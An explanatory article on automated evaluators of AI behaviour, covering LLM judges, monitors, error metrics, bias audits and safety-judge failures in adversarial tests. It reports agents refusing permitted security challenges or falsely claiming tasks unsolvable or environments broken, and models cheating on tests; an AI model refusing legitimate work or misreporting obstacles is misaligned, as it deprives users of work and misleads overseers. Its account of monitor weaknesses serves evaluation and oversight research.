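# Automated evaluators of AI behaviour: accuracy, privacy, fairness, auditing and use in oversight

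## What an automated evaluator does and how its errors are measured

An automated evaluator is a program or an AI model that scores another AI model's behaviour without a person judging each item. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run automated evaluators before they release a model and again while customers use it. Government institutes and outside testers run them too. People use the scores to decide, for instance, whether a model is fit for release or which conversations need a closer look. Most of them never see the items behind the scores, so they need to know how often the scores are wrong and in which direction.

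*Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union, uses the same defining condition. People may write the questions and the marking criteria, but no person marks the individual answers.

### One reply, from question to decision

Suppose a pharmacy chain is testing a chatbot before putting it on its website. One of the 1,000 test questions is whether a customer can take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets. The chatbot replies that this is fine and suggests taking the ibuprofen with food. A pharmacist has written a rubric, or set of scoring criteria, that requires the reply to mention that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure or weaken some blood pressure medicines, and to tell the customer to ask a pharmacist or doctor first.

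A program copies the question, the reply and the rubric into a prompt for a second language model, the LLM judge, which is instructed to judge whether the reply meets the rubric. Inspect is testing software from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its default prompt instructs the judge to write "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect, and the software then extracts the letter with a search pattern. In this example, the judge should return I because the reply has neither the warning nor the referral.

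Sometimes the pattern finds no verdict in the judge's output. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* describes the judge as "the measurement instrument" and separates its failures from those of the model under test. Inspect marks an item incorrect if the pattern finds no answer in the tested model's output, but leaves it unscored and records a grader failure if the pattern finds no verdict in the judge's. If 900 of the 1,000 replies pass, 50 fail and the judge garbles the other 50 verdicts, the chatbot passes 94.7% of the scored replies, but only 90% if the testers count the garbled verdicts against it. The higher figure isn't fully reliable either, because the 50 unscored replies may not resemble the rest. A judge may well fail more often on long or disturbing replies.

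Inspect then writes a log. According to the UK AI Security Institute's documentation, the log records the task, the model, the time of the run, whether the run ended in an error, and the input and output of each sample, among other fields. The institute's *Log Viewer* page recommends storing the extracted answer and an explanation with the score, because a C (correct) or I (incorrect) alone doesn't show what the scorer compared. A full record for an LLM judge consists of a task log of what the chatbot did and a judge log of the judge's input and output. Without the judge log, a pharmacist who doubts a verdict cannot tell whether the judge misread the rubric or the program cut off half of the reply.

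Finally the testers report a pass rate, perhaps with the failures sorted by topic, and a manager decides whether to launch. The ibuprofen reply is one of a thousand counted in that rate. The manager can't tell from the rate whether a poor rubric, a misjudged reply or a faulty search pattern has distorted it.

### Kinds of evaluator

The simplest automated evaluator is a test-based grader, a program that marks an answer by a fixed check. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, describe the common practice of putting hundreds of questions to a model and scoring the answers automatically. Multiple-choice answers are easy to score because the program only has to compare letters. Open-ended questions give a fuller picture of what the model can do, but a simple comparison can't mark the answers.

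A classifier is a model trained on examples to give a text a label or a score, such as a toxicity score for an online comment. Its categories are fixed once training ends. An LLM judge, like the one in the pharmacy's test, applies criteria written in ordinary language in its prompt, so testers can change what it looks for by rewriting the prompt.

A transcript scanner searches the full record of one run of a model, called a transcript, for a named behaviour. The transcript includes the model's messages, its tool calls (commands to other software) and their results. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) built a scanner to look for refusals. They had run an AI agent, a model that acts through tools, on 40 computer-security challenges, ten times each, and its scores were unexpectedly low. They read a few transcripts and found that the scores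 were low because, in several of them, the agent had declined key steps as too dangerous or stopped halfway.

The researchers' first scanner searched for the phrases "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many different words. Their second scanner used an LLM judge to sort transcripts into four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (the agent avoids the task without saying so) and critical refusal (the agent never attempts the task). The judge read whole transcripts, since a model may refuse at first and comply later. In early trials the judge sometimes continued the security challenge instead of grading it, so the researchers had to make the prompt clearer.

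A monitor reads a model's activity in real use and raises alerts. A bank might run one over its chatbot's conversations to warn staff whenever the chatbot asks a customer for a password. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain that tests before release cannot replace monitoring because they mostly take place in controlled settings and a model can respond differently to the same input. Their report, based on workshops and a review of 87 papers, does not settle how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring.

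These names overlap, because a scanner or a monitor may use a keyword search, a classifier or an LLM judge. "Scanner" and "monitor" describe what the tool checks and when.

The main reason to automate evaluation is the volume of transcripts. At five minutes each, a million transcripts would take about 83,000 hours to read, more than forty years of full-time work for one person. CAISI (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has three models review each transcript in its search for cheating on tests. Reading by hand can take prohibitively long, as CAISI points out, and spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour. If 100 of a million transcripts contain a violation, someone who reads 1,000 at random has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one. Automation also makes it easier to apply the same criteria to every model under comparison.

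### Counting the errors

People measure how often an evaluator errs by labelling a sample of items themselves and comparing their labels with its outputs, a process called validation. The comparison sorts each item into one of four cells. The table shows these cells for an imaginary evaluator that searches a million transcripts, 100 of which contain a violation.

| | True violation | No violation | Total |
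|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 95 | 1,000 | 1,095 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 998,900 | 998,905 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true cases that the evaluator flags, here 95 of 100, or 95%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged, here 99.9%. The other 0.1%, which it wrongly flags, is the false-positive rate. The base rate is the share of all items that show the behaviour, here one in ten thousand. Precision is the share of flagged items that are true cases, here 95 of 1,095, or about 9%.

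So an evaluator that catches nearly every violation and wrongly flags only one innocent transcript in a thousand still produces alerts that are mostly false. There are simply so many innocent transcripts that a thousandth of them outnumbers all the violations. In general:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If violations made up 1% of the transcripts, the same evaluator would have a precision of about 91%. If they made up one in ten thousand, it would need a false-positive rate of roughly 0.01%, about a tenth of its actual rate, to reach even 50% precision. Overall accuracy does not show how much precision falls when violations are rare. The evaluator in the table is right about 99.9% of the transcripts, while a program that never flags anything would be right about 99.99%.

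An evaluator with 9% precision can still be useful. At five minutes per transcript, a person can read the 1,095 flagged transcripts in 91 hours and find 95 of the 100 violations. Reading every transcript would take 83,000 hours.

When an evaluator reports its confidence, its owners can trade false detections against missed ones. CAISI's scanner uses three reviewer models, each of which rates its confidence in a detection from 1 to 10, and the published counts include only detections with an average rating of at least 5. Scores of 8, 4 and 2 average 4.7, so a transcript with those scores would not be counted. A higher cut-off would remove false detections but also some true ones.

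When a behaviour is rare, a random sample may contain too few cases to measure sensitivity. For example, 1,000 transcripts from the table would contain 0.1 violations on average. Testers therefore pick samples with more of the rare cases, as Dubois and colleagues recommend. Suppose they test the evaluator in the table on 400 transcripts, half of them violations. It would catch about 190 and raise 0.2 false alerts on average, so its precision would be about 99.9%, compared with 9% in real use. Sensitivity and specificity carry over to real use as long as the cases are alike, but precision depends on how common violations are, and so does the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. For the refusal scanner, Dubois and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.998 on whether the agent refused, in a validation with 400 samples. That is an excellent result for that mix of transcripts,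 but it doesn't show how many false alerts the scanner would raise where one transcript in ten thousand contains a refusal.

Missed cases are even harder to count. Staff who check alerts learn a monitor's precision from their daily work, but they never see what it left unflagged. Dubois and colleagues advise reviewing a sample of the unflagged items too, which works well for common behaviours. In the table, though, 1,000 unflagged transcripts would contain an average of 0.005 missed violations. Their guide also describes two other methods, which are running a broader scanner first and reading what it finds, or adding synthetic examples. With either method, the accuracy of the sensitivity figure depends on how closely those cases resemble the ones that nobody has found.

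### Agreement beyond chance

Many labels, such as "helpful" or "harmful", have no fact that settles them, and testers then ask how far the evaluator agrees with a person. Raw agreement flatters both, because two raters who pass most items will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, removes that part:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

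An LLM judge and a person might each pass 80% of the items and agree on 84% of them. If each had passed items at random at that rate, both would pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the items and both would fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they would agree on 0.68 of the items by chance. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most there could be, which here is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50.

Out of 100 items, the judge and the person both pass 72, both fail 12 and disagree on the other 16. The person fails 20 items, and the judge passes 8 of those. For anyone who relies on the judge to find bad replies, missing 8 out of 20 is much worse than "84% agreement" suggests.

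The gap between percent agreement and kappa widens when labels are rare. Suppose two raters each flag 10 of 1,000 items but have only 2 flagged items in common. They agree on 98.4% of the items, but kappa is about 0.19.

Kappa treats both raters alike, so it does not show which of them is wrong. A judge's kappa also has to be compared with the kappa between human raters. If two pharmacists reach a kappa of 0.50 with each other on the same replies, a judge that reaches 0.50 with either of them agrees about as well as another pharmacist would. Dubois and colleagues therefore call for several human raters for subjective labels, ideally ones who have not seen the scanner's answers. Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are related statistics that can handle more than two raters.

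### The same answer and the right answer

An evaluator is reliable if it gives the same answer when it scores the same item again, and valid if that answer is right. Testers can check reliability without human labels by running the evaluator twice and counting the answers that change. Some change is normal with language models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that outputs can vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, because of factors such as how a provider batches requests.

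High reliability alone does not show that an evaluator is accurate. The keyword search for refusals was perfectly reliable, since it would find "sorry" in the same places on every run, but it would also miss the same refusals each time if they were worded differently. LLM judges have systematic biases too, such as a preference for longer answers, and rerunning a judge cannot expose such a bias because it affects every run.

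Human labels don't fully settle validity either, because the labellers may be working from the same flawed definition. While reviewing the refusal scanner's validation results, Dubois and colleagues noticed agents that gave up on a task and claimed it was unsolvable or that the test environment was broken. The definition of indirect refusal didn't cover this behaviour, despite near-perfect agreement in the validation, so they widened it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science sees a related danger in choosing to automate at all, because it can lead testers to favour whatever a machine scores easily. An LLM judge can check whether the pharmacy's chatbot told the customer to ask a pharmacist, but it is much harder to write a rubric for whether a worried customer would understand the warning, which matters more.

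Reliability can also fail over time. If the company that supplies the judge replaces the model behind it, the chatbot's pass rate may fall from 90% to 86% even though the chatbot has not changed. Drift is a change in scores caused by the evaluator rather than by what it scores. Testers can detect it by having the new judge rescore old replies and comparing the results with the old verdicts, provided they kept both.

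### Limits other than accuracy

An evaluator with a low average error rate may still be unfair to some groups. If its false-positive rate is 0.1% for most users and 0.4% for speakers of one dialect, those speakers are falsely flagged four times as often for the same conduct. If they are a small group, this barely changes the average. Assessing fairness therefore requires measuring error rates separately for each group, using human-labelled cases from each.

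Privacy is another limit. Test transcripts usually contain no private information, but a monitor has to process real conversations, and the staff who check its alerts may read them. Dubois and colleagues list removing personal information as a step in preparing logs. Record-keeping conflicts with privacy because a judge log that lets an outsider recheck a verdict also preserves the conversation behind it for as long as the log exists.

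How much an evaluator's errors matter also depends on what its report can trigger. The evaluator in the table is a useful filter for a reader who has 91 hours to check the transcripts it flags. If a company let the same evaluator close accounts by itself, and each transcript came from a different user, about 1,000 people who had done nothing wrong would lose their accounts, along with 95 who had done something wrong.

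## Language models judging answers: the 2026 audits of accuracy and bias

The usual argument for trusting an LLM judge rests on a test called MT-Bench. Chatbots answer open-ended questions, and a judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues compared the verdicts of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, with those of people. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

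When people disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its judgement. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. These figures are weaker evidence than the agreement rates, because a fluent argument can persuade a reader even if it is wrong. MT-Bench is also small, with only 80 questions according to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024).

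### What 85% agreement is worth

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (June 2026) describe their study, *Reliability without Validity*, as the largest evaluation of LLM judges to date. They tested 21 models from nine providers (ten appear in their list of models), ranging from small, cheap models to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then among the newest. Over five weeks in March and April, they collected about 541,000 judgments on three sets of answer pairs in 118 runs.

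| Benchmark | What the label records | Pairs | Kappa, lowest to highest judge | Average gap between raw agreement and kappa |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MT-Bench | Which answer experts preferred | 2,391 | 0.376 to 0.511 | 38.6 points |
| JudgeBench | Which answer is correct | 350 | 0.271 to 0.875 | 23.7 points |
| RewardBench | Which answer was chosen over the other | 2,981 | 0.616 to 0.898 | 10.2 points |

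On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with experts 79% to 85% of the time, much like GPT-4 in 2023. Each judge's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 33.8 to 41.3 points lower than its raw agreement. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 84.9% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.511.

Chance agreement, to which Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between raw agreement and kappa, explains only part of it. If the three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer, tie) are equally common, two raters agree by luck a third of the time, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. A kappa of 0.48, typical of the stronger judges, would correspond to only about 65% agreement. Ties probably explain the rest. The researchers calculated raw agreement only on pairs where people had picked a winner, as is usual for MT-Bench, whereas kappa seems to cover tied pairs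 as well. If so, LLM judges are fairly good at matching people's choice of the better answer but much worse at recognising when people see no difference.

A judge's rank among the 21 also depended heavily on the benchmark. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where it picked the correct answer in 66% of the pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. MiniMax M2.7 went from 17th to 5th. The paper's abstract gives the largest move as 14 places, but its table of ranks shows 15. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top four on all three benchmarks.

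Some of these changes in rank mean little, because all 21 kappas on MT-Bench lie within 13.5 points of each other and a difference of less than a point can move a judge up or down a place. The benchmarks also measure different things, since an expert may prefer a well-written answer that contains a wrong sum. A pharmacy chain that needs a judge to catch bad medical advice would learn more from a test with correct and incorrect answers than from MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues recommend using at least two benchmarks, one of each type.

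Their results apply to English text and a single prompt for comparing answers. The researchers also switched off or limited the step-by-step reasoning that many newer models do before answering. They did this to make the judges comparable, but the same models might judge better with full reasoning.

### Where judges match people, and what they cost

Norman and colleagues did not measure how well experts agreed with one another, so their kappa of 0.48 doesn't show that a person would have done better. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared judges with people on two other datasets. On PandaLM, which covers a broad range of everyday tasks, the best judge reached a kappa of 0.753, well below the 0.920 that people reached. On 200 answers to technical questions, with three possible grades, the best judge reached 0.620 and people reached 0.562.

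Results for essay marking are also mixed. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had LLM judges score four sets of English essays that two trained people had each marked. On one set, the best judge's typical error was slightly smaller than the typical difference between the two people's scores. It was larger on the other three sets, and almost twice as large on one of them (3.54 points against 1.88).

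Judges do best when the task is narrow. In *GuessArena* (2025), a guessing-game test, GPT-4o's verdicts matched human labels on 92.3% of 1,200 items. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 picked the correct answer about 96% of the time.

Judges are hard to give up because they are cheap. Sunkavalli's study took 110,571 calls and cost about $460, or less than half a cent per call. At five minutes each, a person would need more than 9,000 hours to do as many readings. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in recent studies, a simple grader with a rubric matched or beat more complex methods and was orders of magnitude faster and cheaper than human graders without expert training.

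### Testing for bias

The tests for bias all work by changing something that should not affect the verdict and counting how often the verdict changes. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, built a system that does this for 12 kinds of bias, using a second language model to make the edits. They also ran the judge again on the unedited answers. This control matters because a judge that changes 5% of its verdicts when rerun on the same answers will also change about 5% after an edit, even if the edit has no effect.

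**Position bias** is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of where it is placed. Researchers test for it by showing the judge each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders. In the June audit, the most repeatable judge was Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba. Its verdicts were almost identical when it judged the same JudgeBench pairs several times, with a repeatability score of 0.979 out of 1, but swapping the answers changed its verdict on 36.7% of the pairs.

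Norman and colleagues also measured position bias on MT-Bench as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons that the first answer wins. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.192 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.125, although both had repeatability scores of nearly 0.99. These bias scores may be too high, so the share of verdicts that change when the answers are swapped is the safer figure. If there were no ties, a score of 0.192 would mean that at least 38% of verdicts changed after a swap, but Qwen's changed on only 18.9% of the MT-Bench pairs. Ties might explain the difference, because they lower the first answer's share of wins even when there is no bias.

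That share tends to grow as questions get harder. For the median judge it was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, though for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro it fell to about 2%. Answer order can also invalidate a benchmark's scores. The standard way of loading RewardBench puts the better answer first in every pair, so a judge that always picked the first answer would get a perfect raw score, and kappa would be zero for every judge, however accurate. Norman and colleagues therefore shuffled the order.

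Judging each pair of answers in both orders doubles the number of calls. It cancels out a preference for one position on average, but the two verdicts conflict on some pairs and don't show which is right. A tester can count those pairs as ties or give them to a person. With Qwen 3 8B on JudgeBench, they would make up more than a third of all pairs.

**Length.** Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between the judges' verdicts and the difference in length between two answers. It was negligible, below 0.011 for all 21 judges. However, they used the answers unaltered, so length and quality could vary together. Ye and colleagues instead had a model lengthen an answer without adding information, for example by turning a three-line calculation into a chatty paragraph with the same result.

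Yang and colleagues added a fixed piece of harmless padding to answers, and this test did show the bias, at 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. MiniMax M2.7 was in both studies, and its length correlation in the June audit was 0.0004. The datasets differ too, since Yang and colleagues used deliberately tricky pairs, but a near-zero correlation doesn't guarantee that padding has no effect. Testing padded answers requires another call for each comparison and only measures the bias, so the tester still has to change the judge or the rubric to reduce it.

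Dev and colleagues changed only the layout of an answer, by adding blank lines, extra spaces or indentation. On two of the three benchmarks tested this way, the judges' average scores were lowest on these layout tests, lower than when a model had reworded the whole answer. Testers could strip the layout from every answer before judging it, but that would also remove indentation from code and make it harder to mark down unreadable answers.

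A judge may favour answers from its own model family, a bias called self-preference. This is harder to test because favouritism has to be separated from real differences in quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini wrote every answer labelled A and the larger GPT-4o wrote every answer labelled B. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, A won 72% of the time. The paper acknowledges that this could be position bias, self-preference or both. In a cleaner test, judges from several families would score the same answers in both orders, and human labels would show which answers are better. If one judge rates its own family's answers higher than the people and the other judges do, self-preference is the likely cause.

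The obvious remedy for self-preference is to use a judge from a different family than the models under test. But this may rule out the most accurate judge, and there may be no such judge when the comparison includes models from all the large companies. Norman and colleagues did not test for format bias or self-preference, so the low bias they report for some judges doesn't cover either.

A judge's rating can also depend on the text shown with an answer. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, studied systems in which an AI agent revises its answer after reading messages from other agents. They had six judges rate the same revised answer with and without those messages. Including the messages raised some judges' ratings and lowered others'. Judges gave high ratings to answers known to be right 73.3% of the time when they had no correct answer to compare with, and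 97.5% of the time when they had one. Supplying the correct answer therefore helps a lot, but somebody has to write it, and many open-ended questions have no single correct answer.

When a rubric has several criteria, one general impression can also influence every score. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, asked four older judges to score answers for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. Scores for most pairs of criteria correlated above 0.93, so five scores carried little more information than one. The criterion scores also left 26% of the variation in the overall verdict unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, and up to 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. Sunkavalli found that scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the overlap between the scores, but took five times as many calls.

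### RAND's test kit for judges

Dev and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, built the Judge Reliability Harness, free software that runs many of these tests on any combination of model and rubric. A user supplies answers with known scores. A language model produces altered versions, a second model checks that each alteration does what it should, and a person can accept, edit or reject the result. The judge scores the altered answers, and the software reports how often the judge's scores match the expected ones.

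Some alterations to an answer should not affect its score, such as a new layout, a paraphrase, or a longer or shorter version with the same facts. Others should, as in the label-flip test, where the model rewrites an answer so that it clearly breaks the rubric but keeps its topic and structure. This test detects a judge that passes everything. The harness also submits identical copies of an answer to check whether the judge scores them consistently, and it can write new answers for each level of a scale such as 1 to 6.

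For AI agents, it edits whole transcripts. One model plans the changes, another rewrites the agent's messages one at a time, and a third keeps a summary so that later messages fit the earlier edits. This needed much more human help. A person had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts that the models had edited to include a violation, mainly because the safety training of the editing model, GPT-4o, interfered with writing harmful behaviour.

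Dev and colleagues tried the harness on four benchmarks and found no judge that was reliable on all of them. Judges did well at yes-or-no questions about harmful content and worse at marking school essays from 1 to 6. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly classified 11 of the 16 transcripts with a violation, while the other three judges got 14 each. On 16 transcripts edited to satisfy the rubric, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 12 right and the other three got 15 each. A Llama model, one of the cheaper judges, tended to be the most reliable overall.

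These samples are too small to rank the judges. The other three benchmarks had ten items per test, so one item changed a score by ten percentage points. The researchers kept the samples small because of the cost of altering and checking every item, which anyone else who uses the harness will also face.

### Repeats, juries and debates

If one verdict is unreliable, a tester can ask for several and take the majority. Suppose three judges are each right on 80% of the items. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 51.2% of the items and exactly two are right on 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right on 80%, and the tester has paid for two extra verdicts without improving accuracy.

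Yang and colleagues measured the correlation between errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. When a Qwen3 model judged the tricky pairs repeatedly, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97, compared with 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. They predicted each jury's accuracy with a formula that gives every item its own chance of a correct verdict. When the correlation is high, most items are either easy or hard for every juror, so voting changes little. With a correlation of 0.7, the formula gives the three judges in the example a joint accuracy of about 80.5%, half a percentage point better than one judge alone.

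On the tricky pairs, the formula's corrected predictions missed the juries' actual accuracy by a median of 0.8 points, compared with 7.8 points for predictions that assumed independent errors. Juries made up of different models were also less accurate than they would have been if their errors were independent. Models that learned from similar text and read the same prompt can misjudge the same answer.

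Taking the majority vote of several different models can still help. In *GuessArena*, a jury of several models other than GPT-4o matched human labels on 90.6% of items, while two of its stronger members, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3, each matched about 88%. GPT-4o alone matched 92.3%. A tester who has human labels can find the best single judge and avoid paying for the others, but a jury may be safer for a tester who has no labels.

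Yang and colleagues also let pairs of judges debate for up to three rounds. When they paired the smallest Qwen3 model with a much stronger judge, the accuracy of the final verdict was up to 31.7 points higher than in the first round. It isn't clear how much of this gain came from the debate. If the software couldn't read a verdict in the first round, it recorded a vote for answer A, so some of the gain may have come from verdicts becoming readable in later rounds. The researchers couldn't check this because they had not stored the judges' raw replies.

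### When the judge changes

Yang and colleagues tested whether newer or larger models are better judges by comparing neighbouring versions in two model families: four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. They made 18 comparisons on three sets of answer pairs. After correcting for the number of tests, they found a reliable gain in accuracy in only two, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up. No MiniMax release was reliably more accurate than the one before. The newest, M2.7, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the answers was reversed.

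A newer judge isn't necessarily more accurate, but it may well be stricter or more lenient. Sunkavalli's study, published in August 2026, examined these differences in strictness. Sunkavalli pre-registered it, fixing the hypotheses and rules of analysis before the data came in. Twelve models each scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, the most lenient, Llama 3.3 70B, gave 30 points more than the human markers, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave 189 points fewer, a difference of 219 points between the two models on the same essays.

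The usual statistics don't show this. The correlation between judge and human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all twelve judges, because correlation depends on how the essays compare with each other and doesn't change if a judge scores every essay 100 points too low. Trained people differ far less. On the English essays, the two human markers' average scores were within about 1% of the scale of each other, while the judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. This gap is partly due to comparing eleven judges with only two markers, since a larger group tends to have a wider range, but the judges' spread was still 8 to 15 times as large on a measure that allows for this.

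The differences in strictness barely changed with the temperature setting. The judges' order from lenient to strict mostly held when the Portuguese rubric was reworded, but not when the English one was. These differences have serious consequences wherever there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the Brazilian essays would have passed on their human scores but failed on Amazon Nova Lite's. Adjusting a judge's scores with a sample of human-marked essays removes most of its overall strictness or leniency, but not its errors on individual essays. Averaging repeated scores doesn't make them less strict.

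All five version changes in the study shifted the scores by more than chance could explain. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered them by 133 points, while moving from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised them by 125. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups would see a steep drop in writing scores even if both groups wrote equally well. A careful user could have noticed these changes because the versions had different names. Sunkavalli had also predicted that strictness would change while agreement with human scores stayed the same, but agreement changed too in four of the five cases.

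Sunkavalli planned to have every judge rescore the same 12 essays at three points in the study to catch unannounced changes. No judge's behaviour changed in this check, but Sunkavalli lost access to one judge, Claude Sonnet 4. Between the Portuguese and English rounds of scoring, the provider classed it as a legacy model and blocked access for accounts like Sunkavalli's, so it has no English results. Anyone who relied on it to compare this year's scores with last year's would have had to start again with another judge.

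In Sunkavalli's simulations, rescoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, provided both versions of the model were still available. Detecting the smallest shift, a drop of 19 points between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, took about 100 essays. Each call costs less than half a cent, so even the larger check costs only a few dollars.

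## Measuring how often a model misbehaves with an imperfect judge

Testers often use an LLM judge to estimate a rate, such as the share of a chatbot's replies that are harmful. The judge's errors cancel out only if it wrongly flags as many harmless replies as it misses harmful ones. A judge that wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 replies and misses 10 harmful ones overcounts by 40. Running it on a million replies would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 4 percentage points too high.

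### Safety judges on unusual text

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by researchers at the Technical University of Munich, Mila in Montreal and other institutions, examines judges used in adversarial tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The judges decide whether the model's output is harmful.

The researchers collected outputs from four models on 100 test questions that ask for something harmful. An automated judge called StrongREJECT flagged outputs as harmful, and people then labelled 6,642 of the flagged outputs on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), where 3 or more counted as harmful. They rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful, so StrongREJECT was wrong about almost four in five of the outputs it flagged in this sample. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.)

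The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the labelled outputs. Half were harmful, so guessing would score 50%. The judges' average accuracy was little better, at 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures), and one judge scored only 45% in one type of test. A different cut-off wouldn't have helped much. Depending on the type of test, a judge called JailJudge gave a randomly chosen harmful output a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, where chance is 50%.

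According to the paper, this happens because developers train and check these judges on ordinary harmful answers and refusals, whereas adversarial tests can produce distorted text that resembles neither. Models also differ in writing style, and subtle propaganda may be harder to recognise than explicit violence. These effects combine unpredictably, so the same type of test produced some of the hardest outputs to judge from one model and much easier ones from another. Judges also react to surface wording. Earlier research cited in the paper found that an apologetic opening alone could shift judges' preferences by up to 98%.

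The near-chance result applies only to outputs that StrongREJECT had already flagged. This selection removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so accuracy over all outputs would be higher. The human labels record whether the model tried to comply, not whether its answer was correct or would work, so a judge assessing real danger could reasonably label some outputs differently. But failure rates depend on the flagged outputs, where the judges performed poorly.

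Testers typically record a failure on a question if the judge flags any one of the model's outputs, so a single false alarm counts as a failure. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, and a model gives 100 harmless outputs to a question, there's a 63% chance that the judge flags at least one. The researchers corrected for this by multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, so a reported rate of 60% with a precision of 22% becomes 13%. In one comparison, the type of test with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected rate. The correction can't account for harmful outputs that StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the outputs it didn't flag.

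Agreement between judges did not reliably indicate accuracy. On some questions they were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. A judge was also less accurate on items that all the other judges got wrong, with accuracy falling in three cases from 51–59% to 17–30%. Keeping only the 41 questions that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70%, but a test limited to those questions leaves out the harms that judges find hardest to recognise.

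### Microsoft's checks on its own judges

PyRIT is Microsoft's software for testing AI models for harmful behaviour. *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026) describes how the company checks PyRIT's judges. Staff had noticed that the judges sometimes flagged off-topic replies as harmful and missed harmful content that came with disclaimers and polite wording. To measure how often this happened, colleagues and outside specialists spent months writing and grading several hundred pairs of prompts and replies. PyRIT runs a judge on these pairs and calculates its accuracy and F1 score or, for judges that rate harm on a scale, the average difference between the judge's rating and the human grade.

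PyRIT stores the judge's accuracy figures under a hash, a code computed from the judge's model, prompt, rubric, temperature and other settings. If a tester rewrites the rubric, the hash changes and the old figures no longer apply. When PyRIT reports a failure rate, it prints the judge's accuracy figures beside it if it has them stored for that exact configuration.

The hash covers only the settings available to the software. If a provider altered a model without renaming it, the hash would stay the same and PyRIT would keep showing the old figures, since by default it doesn't repeat a validation whose settings and data haven't changed. Several hundred pairs is also a small sample when spread over many kinds of harm. With 30 pairs for one kind, a measured accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

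### Judges that approve almost everything

Accuracy alone doesn't show how far a reported rate is from the true one, because false positives and false negatives shift the rate in opposite directions. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured the two separately in *Beyond Consensus*. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, and the same models then judged whether each piece was valid. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models, five of them for this study, which took about 200 hours.

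Most of the judges approved over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but had the lowest approval rate for valid feedback, 83.8%. All 14 judges missed more than a quarter of the invalid items. Jain and colleagues call this tendency to approve invalid feedback agreeableness. A judge can have it and still score high on overall accuracy, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

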